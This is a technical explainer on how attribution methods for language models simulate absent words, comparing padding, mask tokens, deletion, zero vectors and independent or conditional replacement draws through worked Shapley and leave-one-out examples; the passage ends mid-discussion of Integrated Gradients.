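# Padding Tokens or Random Replacement Words: How Attribution Methods for Language Models Simulate Missing Input

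## Why a missing word needs a substitute

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. For a language model, each word in the text gets a score, which is positive if the word raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these scores to check what evidence a model relies on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. The scores for one post showed that the prediction rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were labelled "Atheism".

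Many attribution methods compare a model's output on the whole text with its output when some words are absent, and credit the absent words with the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people assign blame in much the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. This comparison is hard to make with a language model, because most models offer no way to leave a word blank. Whoever runs the method has to decide what the model receives in place of the missing word, and the scores depend on that decision.

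### What the model receives

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole, and it splits rarer ones into pieces. In Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, for example, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. An attribution method can score the pieces separately or remove all the pieces of a word together.

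Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training and that represents the token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google text model of the same name that adds up three embeddings for every token: one for the token itself, one for its place in the sequence, and one for the text segment it belongs to.

BERT is a transformer, the type of network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) presents as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer passes the token vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and the network computes new weights for each text. In the phrase "not bad", attention adds information from "not" to the vector for "bad". BERT uses context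 from both sides of a token, while OpenAI's GPT models use only the context to its left.

The attention mask is an additional input that switches positions off. A position whose mask value is zero gets no attention weight from the other tokens. The mask is normally used to hide padding, the filler added to make the texts in a batch the same length.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Removing a word from a sentence is easier than removing a value from a table of patient data, because a sentence can have any length. But the model receives the shortened sentence as another complete input, with every later word moved up one position and nothing to mark where the missing word was.

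### The value function

Suppose a model rates film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and gives the review "Not bad" a 0.7. To divide the credit between the two words, a removal-based method needs the model's output with only "not" present, with only "bad" present, and with neither.

The value function v(S) supplies these numbers. Let N be the set of all n words in the text and S any selection from it; v(S) is then the output that the method assigns to the text when only the words in S are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, judge the value function to be often the most consequential modelling choice in methods based on the Shapley value, defined further on. For the review, suppose that some convention for absence gives these values (invented, like the 0.7, for illustration):

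| Words present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| both | 0.7 |

Only the last row comes straight from the model. The other three depend on the convention.

Not every substitute fully removes part of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sets two requirements for a function that extends a model to partial inputs. The function must return the model's own output when every feature (a part of the input, here a word) is present, and it must not depend on the values of absent features. Blurring part of an image fails the second requirement because a trace of the original remains. A synonym would also fail it, since the choice of synonym depends on the word it replaces.

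### Two separate choices

Covert and colleagues compared 26 removal-based methods and found that three choices specify each one: how to remove features, which model behaviour to track, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The behaviour could be the model's error over a whole dataset, but in attribution as defined here it is always one output for one text, such as the probability of the label "positive" or of a particular next word. That leaves the removal and summary rules, and *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) sorts methods for language models by these two choices. The removal rule determines v(S), and the summary rule turns the many values of v(S) into one score per word.

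Any removal rule can go with any summary rule. Covert and colleagues list five methods that all compute Shapley values for a single prediction and differ only in how they remove features. They also list pairs that differ only in the summary, such as occlusion and RISE, two image methods that both overwrite pixels with zeros. In their experiments, they combined the parts into more than 60 new methods. The name of a method often specifies only one of the two rules. A reader who learns only that someone "computed Shapley values" for a sentence does not know what replaced the missing words.

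**Leave-one-out** is the simplest summary. It scores word i by the change in output when that word alone is absent:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

In the review, "not" gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and "bad" gets 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With a fixed filler, scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, but leave-one-out doesn't account for how words work together. If a review has both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either one may change little because the other still makes the review positive, so both can score near zero. Covert and colleagues make this point about correlated features in general.

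**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates a complicated model with a simple one for texts similar to a given text. It makes many copies of the text, keeps a random number of words in each, and runs the complicated model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros marking which words each copy still has. Copies more similar to the original get more weight in the fit, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In the original version for text, removing a word removes all its occurrences.

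**The Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work: each employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit that he or she adds to every possible group of colleagues. For words, imagine starting from an empty text and adding the words one at a time. Each word changes the output by some amount when it arrives, and that amount depends on which words are already there. The Shapley value averages it over all possible orders of arrival:

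$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "bad" comes first, it moves the output from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −0.4. If it comes second, it moves the output from 0.4 to 0.7, a change of +0.3. Its score is the average, −0.05. The same calculation gives "not" a score of 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.2, the difference between the model's output for the full text (0.7) and for the empty text (0.5). Shapley values always sum to v(N) − v(∅), so their total depends on what the model outputs when every word is absent.

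The two summaries disagree about the sign of "bad", though they use the same table. Their scores also depend on what replaces a missing word. Suppose that a different substitute for "bad" raises v for "not" alone from 0.4 to 0.8, perhaps because the method samples words like "disappointing", which read as praise after "not". With the same model, review and arithmetic, the leave-one-out score of "bad" drops from 0.3 to −0.1, and its Shapley value from −0.05 to −0.25.

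Explanations from different attribution methods diverge considerably in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But the six methods differ in more than their substitutes, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the disagreement the substitutes cause.

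Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every subset of the words, or 1,048,576 values for a 20-word sentence. In practice, programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, which for a language model takes at least a couple of hundred calls, according to Mindful Modeler. A regression like LIME's can produce the estimate. Covert and colleagues show that without LIME's penalty for complexity, one way of weighting the partly emptied copies yields exactly the leave-one-out scores, and they cite earlier proofs that another weighting yields the Shapley values. The summaries therefore differ in how much weight they give each altered text, but all of them are calculated from the model's responses to altered text.

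**Integrated Gradients**, developed by Sundararajan and colleagues, accumulates the gradient of the output (its rate of change as each input number changes) along a straight line from a baseline to the embeddings of the real input. For text, the baseline is typically a zero embedding. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline, so this method, like the others, needs a stand-in for absent words.

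### The ways to fill a gap

Some substitutes depend on a particular kind of model. BERT is a masked language model, trained to restore hidden words. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random, and BERT had to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They replaced a picked token with a special symbol, the mask token, 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. They varied the replacement because the mask token does not appear in fine-tuning, the further training that fits the model to a task such as rating reviews.

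An attribution method can replace a missing word with a masked language model's mask token or with a word the model predicts would fit. Models trained only to predict the next word, such as GPT, normally have no mask token.

The main options for an absent word are these:

- Deletion: cut the word out and close up the text.
- Hiding from attention: leave the word where it is and set its entry in the attention mask to zero.
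- Zero vector: keep the position and replace the word's embedding with zeros.
- Padding token: insert the symbol that normally evens out the lengths of texts.
- Unknown token: insert the symbol that some tokenizers reserve for strings outside their vocabulary.
- Mask token: insert the symbol that a masked language model learned to replace with a fitting word.
- Independent draws: sample replacement words, usually from a corpus, without regard to the words that remain, and average the outputs.
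- Conditional draws: sample replacement words that fit the words that remain, usually from a second language model, and average the outputs.

The baseline is whatever stands in for the absent words. With any of the first six options, each set S gives one altered input, and v(S) is the model's output on it. With draws, v(S) is an average over many altered texts, so the method needs correspondingly more runs. Independent draws are also called "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional draws are also called "observational".

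Researchers can also change the model instead of the text. Covert and colleagues describe some methods that train a model on inputs with gaps, so that it learns to treat a filler as a missing value, and others that train a separate model for every subset of features. The second approach would require more than a million models for the 20-word sentence. Lundberg and Lee observe that an earlier Shapley method avoids retraining by sampling replacement values for the absent features.

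## Deciding which quantity to estimate

The choice of replacement for missing input determines what the scores measure, so it makes sense to choose the quantity before the replacement. The possible replacements lead to three kinds of value function: the output at a fixed baseline, the mean output over independent draws, and the mean output over conditional draws. Deleting tokens or hiding them from attention counts as a fixed baseline here.

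### Three value functions

Write x for the text to explain, f for the model's output, x_S for the words that stay and S̄ for the set of absent words. With a fixed baseline b,

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

If b consists of padding tokens, removing "bad" from "not bad" means running the model on "not" followed by padding. The scores then explain how the real text differs from one particular alternative, so they are only as useful as that alternative is meaningful. A 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues illustrates this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

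Independent draws replace the single filler with an average:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim p}\big[f(x_S,\, X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here p is the distribution of texts in some corpus, X′ is a random text from it, and 𝔼 is the average over all such texts. The result is the expected output after keeping the words in S and replacing the others with the words in the same positions of an unrelated text from the corpus.

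Conditional draws restrict the average to texts that contain the remaining words:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim p}\big[f(X') \mid X'_S = x_S\big]$$

The conditional mean is the model output that someone would expect if they saw only the words in S and knew how people usually complete them. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) favour it because they want v(S) to be as close to the model's output on the full input as the known words allow, and the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error.

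These quantities have other names in the literature. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting Shapley values Baseline Shapley, Random Baseline Shapley and Conditional Expectations Shapley. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls independent draws "off-manifold" and conditional draws "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that realistic data occupy.

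The Shapley values for independent draws are the average of the Shapley values computed with each text in the corpus as a fixed baseline, as the 2022 survey points out. Independent and conditional draws have the same distribution when the absent words do not depend on the remaining ones, but in a sentence the absent words nearly always do depend on them. For example, after "Hong", the next word is probably "Kong". In practice, the averages for both kinds of draws are estimated from a limited number of draws, so they have some sampling error.

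### When a fixed token can stand in for an average

Lundberg and Lee explain when a single run with a fixed filler gives the same answer as an average over many draws. Their method, SHAP, starts from the conditional mean and simplifies it with two assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional mean equals the mean over independent draws. If the model is also linear, that mean equals the model's output at the average input.

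For a language model, linear means linear in the embeddings:

$$f = c + \sum_i w_i \cdot e_i$$

Here c is a constant, e_i is the embedding at position i, and w_i is a list of fixed weights for that position. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Let μ_i be the mean embedding of the replacement words at position i. Since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big] = c + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \cdot e_i + \sum_{i \in \bar S} w_i \cdot \mu_i$$

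The right-hand side is the model's output with the mean embedding in every gap.

In a linear model, a padding token gives the same output as the average over independent draws if w_i · e_pad = w_i · μ_i at every absent position. The padding embedding can differ from the mean embedding as long as both move the output by the same amount. Both leave-one-out and the Shapley value give word i a score of w_i · (e_i − μ_i) with independent draws and w_i · (e_i − e_pad) with padding. Suppose that "bad" moves the output by −2, the average word by +1 and the padding token by −3. Then "bad" scores −3 with independent draws and +1 with padding. The two scores differ by the same amount for every word that could fill that position, so padding ranks "bad", "dull" and "great" there in the same order as independent draws do, but it can change the order of words in different positions.

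No fixed token can do the same for conditional draws, even in a linear model, because the mean embedding of the plausible replacements depends on the remaining words. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each input has a mean of 0 and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). With independent inputs, both kinds of draws give the scores 1, 2 and 3. When x₂ and x₃ are correlated, conditional draws split the credit between them, and each of their scores approaches 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

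Interactions between words break the equality for independent draws as well. Suppose one number in each embedding is −1 for "not" and "bad" and +1 for "very" and "good", and the model's output is the product of the two words' numbers. In a corpus where half the phrases are "not bad" and half are "very good", every phrase scores 1, so the mean output is 1. But the number averages 0 in each slot, so the output at the mean embedding is 0 × 0 = 0. Transformers contain many such products because attention multiplies information from one word by a weight that depends on other words.

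With only one word absent, the shortcut would still work in this example, because the other factor stays constant. It fails if the model also responds nonlinearly to a single word. Logistic regression, for example, adds up one weight per word and applies a nonlinear function to turn the sum into a probability. It meets the linearity condition if the scores explain the sum, but not if they explain the probability. A transformer applies nonlinear functions inside every layer. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues adds that the mean of a categorical variable often corresponds to something that doesn't exist, such as a person who is half male and half female. A mean embedding likewise belongs to no word, so a nonlinear model's output there may not resemble its output on any actual text.

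### "Not bad" with three substitutes

Suppose that all reviews have two words, "not" or "very" followed by "bad" or "good". These invented numbers replace the earlier ones for "not bad":

| Phrase | Model output | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| very bad | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| not good | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| very good | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The model also returns 0.15 for padding followed by "bad", 0.3 for "not" followed by padding, and 0.6 for two padding tokens. With padding as the baseline, these outputs are the value function.

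Independent draws require the overall frequency of each word. "Bad" ends 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30 of the phrases and "good" ends 0.70. "Not" begins 0.30 and "very" begins 0.70. This gives

- only "not" present: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38
- only "bad" present: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.31
- neither present, with both words taken from one corpus phrase: 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.828

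Conditional draws use frequencies among the phrases that contain the remaining word. Of the 0.30 that begin with "not", 0.27 end in "bad", which is 90%. Of the 0.30 that end in "bad", 90% begin with "not". This gives

- only "not" present: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- only "bad" present: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
- neither present: 0.828 again, since there is no word to condition on

| Words present | Padding | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
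|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| "bad" | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Shapley value of "not" averages its effect when it arrives first and its effect when it arrives after "bad":

- padding: ½ [(0.3 − 0.6) + (0.8 − 0.15)] = 0.175
- independent draws: ½ [(0.38 − 0.828) + (0.8 − 0.31)] = 0.021
- conditional draws: ½ [(0.74 − 0.828) + (0.8 − 0.73)] = −0.009

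For "bad", the same steps give

- padding: ½ [(0.15 − 0.6) + (0.8 − 0.3)] = 0.025
- independent draws: ½ [(0.31 − 0.828) + (0.8 − 0.38)] = −0.049
- conditional draws: ½ [(0.73 − 0.828) + (0.8 − 0.74)] = −0.019

Leave-one-out needs only the last three rows of the value table. With padding, for instance, "not" scores 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

| Substitute | Shapley, "not" | Shapley, "bad" | Leave-one-out, "not" | Leave-one-out, "bad" |
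|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Independent draws | 0.021 | −0.049 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Conditional draws | −0.009 | −0.019 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Replacing padding with independent draws changes the value of the empty text most. It rises from 0.6, the score of two padding tokens, to 0.828, the average score of a phrase in this corpus, which is high because two thirds of the phrases are "very good". "Not bad" scores 0.8, above the padded text but slightly below the average phrase, so the Shapley values sum to 0.2 with padding and to −0.028 with draws. The higher empty value lowers each word's Shapley value by 0.114. The values of the single words also rise, by 0.08 for "not" and 0.16 for "bad", which shifts 0.04 of credit from "not" to "bad". Together, these changes move the Shapley value of "bad" from slightly positive to slightly negative.

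Switching from independent to conditional draws leaves the sum at −0.028 but changes how much one word reveals about the other. In this corpus, 90% of the occurrences of "bad" follow "not", so v for "bad" alone rises from 0.31 to 0.73. The leave-one-out score of "not" falls from 0.49 to 0.07, because it can't exceed the 10% chance of drawing a different word times the change in output that word would cause. The model is as sensitive to "not" as before, since replacing it with "very" still lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1.

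When several words are absent, "independent draws" can still mean more than one thing. The calculation above took both words from one phrase. A program could also draw each word separately, which the 2022 survey calls the "product of marginals". This would produce "very bad" and "not good" 21% of the time each, instead of 3%. The value of the empty text would fall to 0.576, and the Shapley values would become 0.147 for "not" and 0.077 for "bad". The score of "bad" would therefore be positive again, although the model and the word frequencies are the same.

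### Removal as an intervention

The dispute over which average to use goes back to Lundberg and Lee, who assumed independent features as an approximation because the conditional mean is hard to compute. Aas and colleagues accepted the conditional mean as the target and tried to approximate it better. They argued that features are rarely independent in real data and that, when dependence is strong, the independence assumption can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. They extended Lundberg and Lee's estimator to draw replacements that fit the known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also describes the independence approach as biased when features depend on each other, which is true if the conditional mean is the target.

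Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the conditional mean as the target. They think Lundberg and Lee's approximation to it was the right quantity all along, and that estimating the conditional mean more accurately makes SHAP worse. Their argument uses the distinction between observing and intervening from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Observing a feature's value also changes what one should believe about the features associated with it, whereas setting the value leaves those features unchanged. They argue that finding out what an input contributes to the output therefore requires setting it.

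They then separate the features of a thing in the world from the inputs that a program receives. The features may depend on each other in complicated ways, but a person at the keyboard can change one input and leave the rest alone. The only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output, and from this they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

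where Y is the model's output and "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the mean over independent draws. The intervention cuts the link between the kept and the absent features, but the absent features keep their links to each other. In the example above, this corresponds to taking both words from one phrase.

This step works well for text. Anyone can type "very" in place of "not" and run the model again, and no hidden cause interferes with the edit. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) objects that causal arguments often need assumptions that are hard to verify, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. That matters for a claim about the world, such as that harsher reviews reduce sales, but much less for a claim about what a program does with its input. The paper also raises an objection that is harder to answer, that a model's output in a region without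 data is an extrapolation no data can confirm. Janzing and colleagues show that overwriting words is a legitimate intervention, but a model's response to "not" followed by "battery" may still reveal little about how it processed "not bad".

Their experiments don't settle which quantity to estimate either. They used linear models, took the correct score of each feature to be its weight times its distance from the mean, and found that independent draws came closer to that score than conditional draws did. But in a linear model, independent draws produce exactly this score. The experiments measure how far apart the two quantities are, and anyone who wanted the conditional quantity would have chosen a different standard.

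### Credit for words that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues make a stronger argument with a small example that carries over directly to text. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Kong" and 0 otherwise, half of all texts contain "Hong Kong", and neither word occurs without the other. For a text with both words, the output is 1 and the corpus average is 0.5, leaving a difference of 0.5 to divide between the words. With independent draws, "Kong" gets the full 0.5 and "Hong" gets 0. With conditional draws, each word gets 0.25 because "Hong" alone implies "Kong", even though the classifier never checks for "Hong".

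Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature to score zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. Fixed baselines and independent draws satisfy the axiom, but conditional draws violate it. In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used only three of ten measurements, and conditional draws gave nonzero scores to the seven unused ones. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it ignores. They prefer a fixed baseline, though this still leaves open which baseline to use.

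Read literally, the axiom rarely applies to language models, since almost any word can affect the output in some context. The practical concern is that a model may rely heavily on one word of a familiar phrase and barely on the others, and conditional draws will make their scores more equal. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes three questions that are often confused: whether a feature is causally relevant to an outcome, whether it is statistically associated with the outcome, and whether it is useful for predicting it. A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. "Hong" in the example is causally irrelevant to the classifier's output but predicts it perfectly.

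Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a problem with conditional means that is worse for text than for tables. The simplest way to compute a conditional mean is to average the model's outputs over all cases in the data that share the known features. If every feature value of the input is unique, the only match is the input itself. Whichever feature is added first then gets the whole difference between the model's output on the input and its average output, and averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score. Single words recur in a corpus, but a combination of six or seven words in the same positions often occurs only once. Conditional draws for text therefore need a second language model to supply the completions, so the scores also depend on that model's predictions.

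### Implausible text

The main argument for conditional draws is that independent draws create unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, because splicing two data points together gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, and its behaviour on such inputs is uncontrolled.

They tested this on artificial data with known answers. Each of 10,000 data points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value, which made the point an outlier. A detector found every outlier, and the correct explanation was that the first five features didn't match the rest. With independent draws, the five highest scores did not all go to those five features in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest.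 Independent draws created mismatched features, so the detector reported outliers even when the five odd features were absent. Conditional draws made far fewer errors.

A classifier that detects ungrammatical sentences is a close parallel in text. If a program overwrites half the words of a sentence at random, the result is nearly always ungrammatical, whichever words remain, so the scores provide little information about where the original mistake was. A sentiment classifier is less vulnerable, since an ungrammatical sentence with "superb" in it may still be classified as positive. How much harm implausible text does depends on the task and on the model, and a user can check how the model responds to it. Frye and colleagues generated their own data, so they could sample from the exact conditional distribution, which nobody can do with text.

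Their other main argument is that independent draws can hide a model's reliance on sensitive features. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. With independent draws, the new model's score for sex was zero. With conditional draws, the two models got similar scores for sex, because other features still carried information about it.

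In text, information such as an applicant's gender is usually spread over many words. A program that grades job applications might respond to first names but ignore pronouns. If replacement words are drawn independently of the remaining text, "she" gets a score of zero, which correctly indicates that deleting the pronouns would not change the grade. If they are drawn conditionally on the remaining text, "she" gets a nonzero score because it makes certain names more likely, and this correctly indicates that grades vary with gender. The zero alone would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the program disadvantages women. A developer trying to repair the program would waste time on the pronouns if only the conditional score were available.

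Conditional draws give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic data. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it's a limitation for someone who wants to know how a model handles odd prompts. Earlier work had shown that a developer can get almost any explanation from independent draws by changing a model's behaviour only on implausible inputs. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that conditional means are vulnerable in the same way, and say that sampling them takes 10 to 100 model runs for every v(S). They propose a value function that depends on both the model's output and the probability of the altered input. For text, this would require a probability for every altered sentence, which again has to come from a second language model.

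### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that whether independent or conditional draws are better depends on what the user wants to learn. They describe independent draws as "true to the model" and conditional draws as "true to the data", and give one case for each.

The first case is a bank customer who wants to know how to get a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, set up to ten of them to their average values in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent draws. This result was nearly guaranteed, as they partly acknowledge, because the test replaces features with their means, and in a linear model, independent draws give the highest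 scores to the features for which that replacement changes the output most.

The argument for conditional draws uses the example of a biologist who wants the model only to help find out which genes affect the response to a drug. One study tested this with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did, because they also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But independent draws did about as well when the Lasso was replaced with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. The conditional calculation took six hours, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Whether conditional draws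 are worth the extra computing time therefore depends partly on whether the model concentrates on a few of several redundant features, which is usually unknown for a large language model.

Most attribution for language models resembles the loan case. The developer of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" wants to know what this classifier responds to. If it used only "Posting", and "Host" nearly always appeared alongside, conditional draws would give "Host" credit that belongs to "Posting". A linguist who wants to know which words in reviews signal the writer's opinion is closer to the biologist. Frye and colleagues show that conditional scores describe the data when the model's probabilities match the true ones, but a language model's errors would look like facts about reviews. Conditional scores also show association, not causation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring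 a feature's importance for a real-world outcome requires causal context. It computes that importance by intervening on the other features in a causal model of the data, but nobody has such a model of how the words in a review come about.

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, compared independent and conditional draws on actual text. A fine-tuned BERT model classified "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu's reference ranking of the words, from most to least supportive of that label, was "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". With both kinds of draws, "confusing" and "fun" came out as the most influential words, but "plot" and "but" often ranked in the wrong place.

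The conditional case shows how a replacement that fits the sentence can distort a score. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 0.51. Because replacing "plot" with "practice" raises the probability, "plot" appears to count against the negative label. Whether a word is "misplaced" depends on the reference ranking, though. NLP researchers proposed candidate rankings, and Lu selected among them with tests that replace words with padding. The reference ranking is therefore already biased towards padding, and the example is better evidence that the choice of replacement matters than that either kind of draw is wrong.

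Lu's remedy is to give more weight to replacements that leave the model unsure of the label, so that "practice" would count for less if the model took it as a sign of a bad review. This changes the quantity being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate. The new quantity is an average over uninformative replacements, which is closer to what people hope to get when they use a padding token as a neutral filler.

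## Filling gaps with a fixed token

The main difficulty with a fixed token is finding one that the model treats as missing input. Padding is a common choice and seems suitable because it has no content. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) uses the padding embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, LIME, leave-one-out and Shapley values. But padding normally has no effect only because the attention mask hides it, and attribution methods usually leave it visible.

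### Padding in training and in an explanation

If one text in a batch has 12 tokens and another has 7, the program adds five padding tokens to the shorter one and hides them with the attention mask. It also leaves them out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training therefore doesn't teach the network how to respond to padding as an input. If nothing else changes the padding embedding, it keeps its initial value, which may be random numbers or zeros.

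Suppose an attribution method replaces "not" in "the plot is not bad" with the padding embedding and leaves the attention mask set to one. The model adds the position embedding for the fourth position and passes the result to the first layer. In each layer, attention assigns every visible position a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Padding gets part of this weight, which leaves less for the real words, and it adds its own content to every vector, including the one for "bad". Training did not determine whether padding in that position should act like a neutral word, a negative word or the end of the text.

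Some programs infer the attention mask from token IDs, so they would mask the inserted padding. A paper that reports "padding" as its baseline may therefore have used padding that the model attends to or padding that it ignores, and often readers can only tell which from the code.

Researchers disagree about whether the padding embedding is untrained. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) says it is, while *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests that pretraining or fine-tuning may have changed it. Both can be partly right. BERT uses the same embedding table for its input and for scoring candidate words at its output. Each time it predicts a hidden word, training lowers the scores of the wrong candidates, which always include padding. This can change the padding embedding without teaching the network how to respond to padding in the middle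 of a sentence.

### Five alternatives

The other fixed substitutes differ in what the remaining words can attend to and whether those words keep their positions. The table shows what happens when each one replaces "not" in "the plot is not bad".

| Substitute | What the other words can attend to in the gap | Position of "bad" | How common in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible padding | padding embedding and position | fifth | absent |
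| Zero vector | position only | fifth | absent |
| Unknown token | unknown-token embedding and position | fifth | rare |
| Mask token | mask embedding and position | fifth | common in masked pretraining, usually absent in fine-tuning |
| Deletion | no gap remains | fourth | depends on the shortened text |
| Hiding from attention | nothing | fifth | common, but mostly at the ends of texts |

The **zero vector** replaces the word's embedding. BERT adds the position and segment embeddings to it and rescales the sum to a standard size before the first layer, so the network still receives a vector of roughly normal length that encodes a position but no word.

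The **unknown token** appears in training, but only in texts with rare symbols or other strings outside the vocabulary. If those texts were mostly sloppy, angry reviews, the token could lower a predicted rating by itself. Some tokenizers, including GPT-2's, can encode any string, so they don't need an unknown token.

Masked language models are trained with the **mask token**, but only in moderate amounts (about 12% of the tokens in BERT's training). Leave-one-out masks a smaller share of a long sentence, but Shapley values also require texts in which nearly every word is masked. The mask token also leads the network to infer the missing word. After "Hong", for example, the vector at a masked position may come to resemble the one for "Kong". A predictable word can therefore keep some of its influence after it is removed, so it may get a low score even if the model relies on it.

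**Deletion** adds no strange vector, and the result can be fluent, as in "the plot is bad". But it shifts every later word and puts words side by side that were apart. If a method keeps only "not" and "good" from "not bad, just good fun", deletion produces the phrase "not good", whereas a filler would keep the two words three positions apart. A deleted word's score therefore includes the effect of any new phrase the deletion creates.

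**Hiding a word from attention** leaves the other words in place and divides its attention weight among them. They then attend only to real tokens, though a gap in the middle of the sequence is unusual. The program has to hide the word in every layer, because the other words can pick up information from it in any layer where it is visible. It also has to take the output from a position that isn't hidden. BERT classifiers usually use a marker at the start of the text, which can stay visible, but a GPT model predicts the next word from the last position, so hiding the last word also disturbs the prediction.

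### Where the baseline enters Integrated Gradients

Most comparisons of fixed baselines for text use Integrated Gradients. Write e for the embeddings of the real text, b for the baseline embeddings and f for the model's output. The score for the j-th number in the embedding of word i is

$$\text{IG}_{ij} = (e_{ij} - b_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

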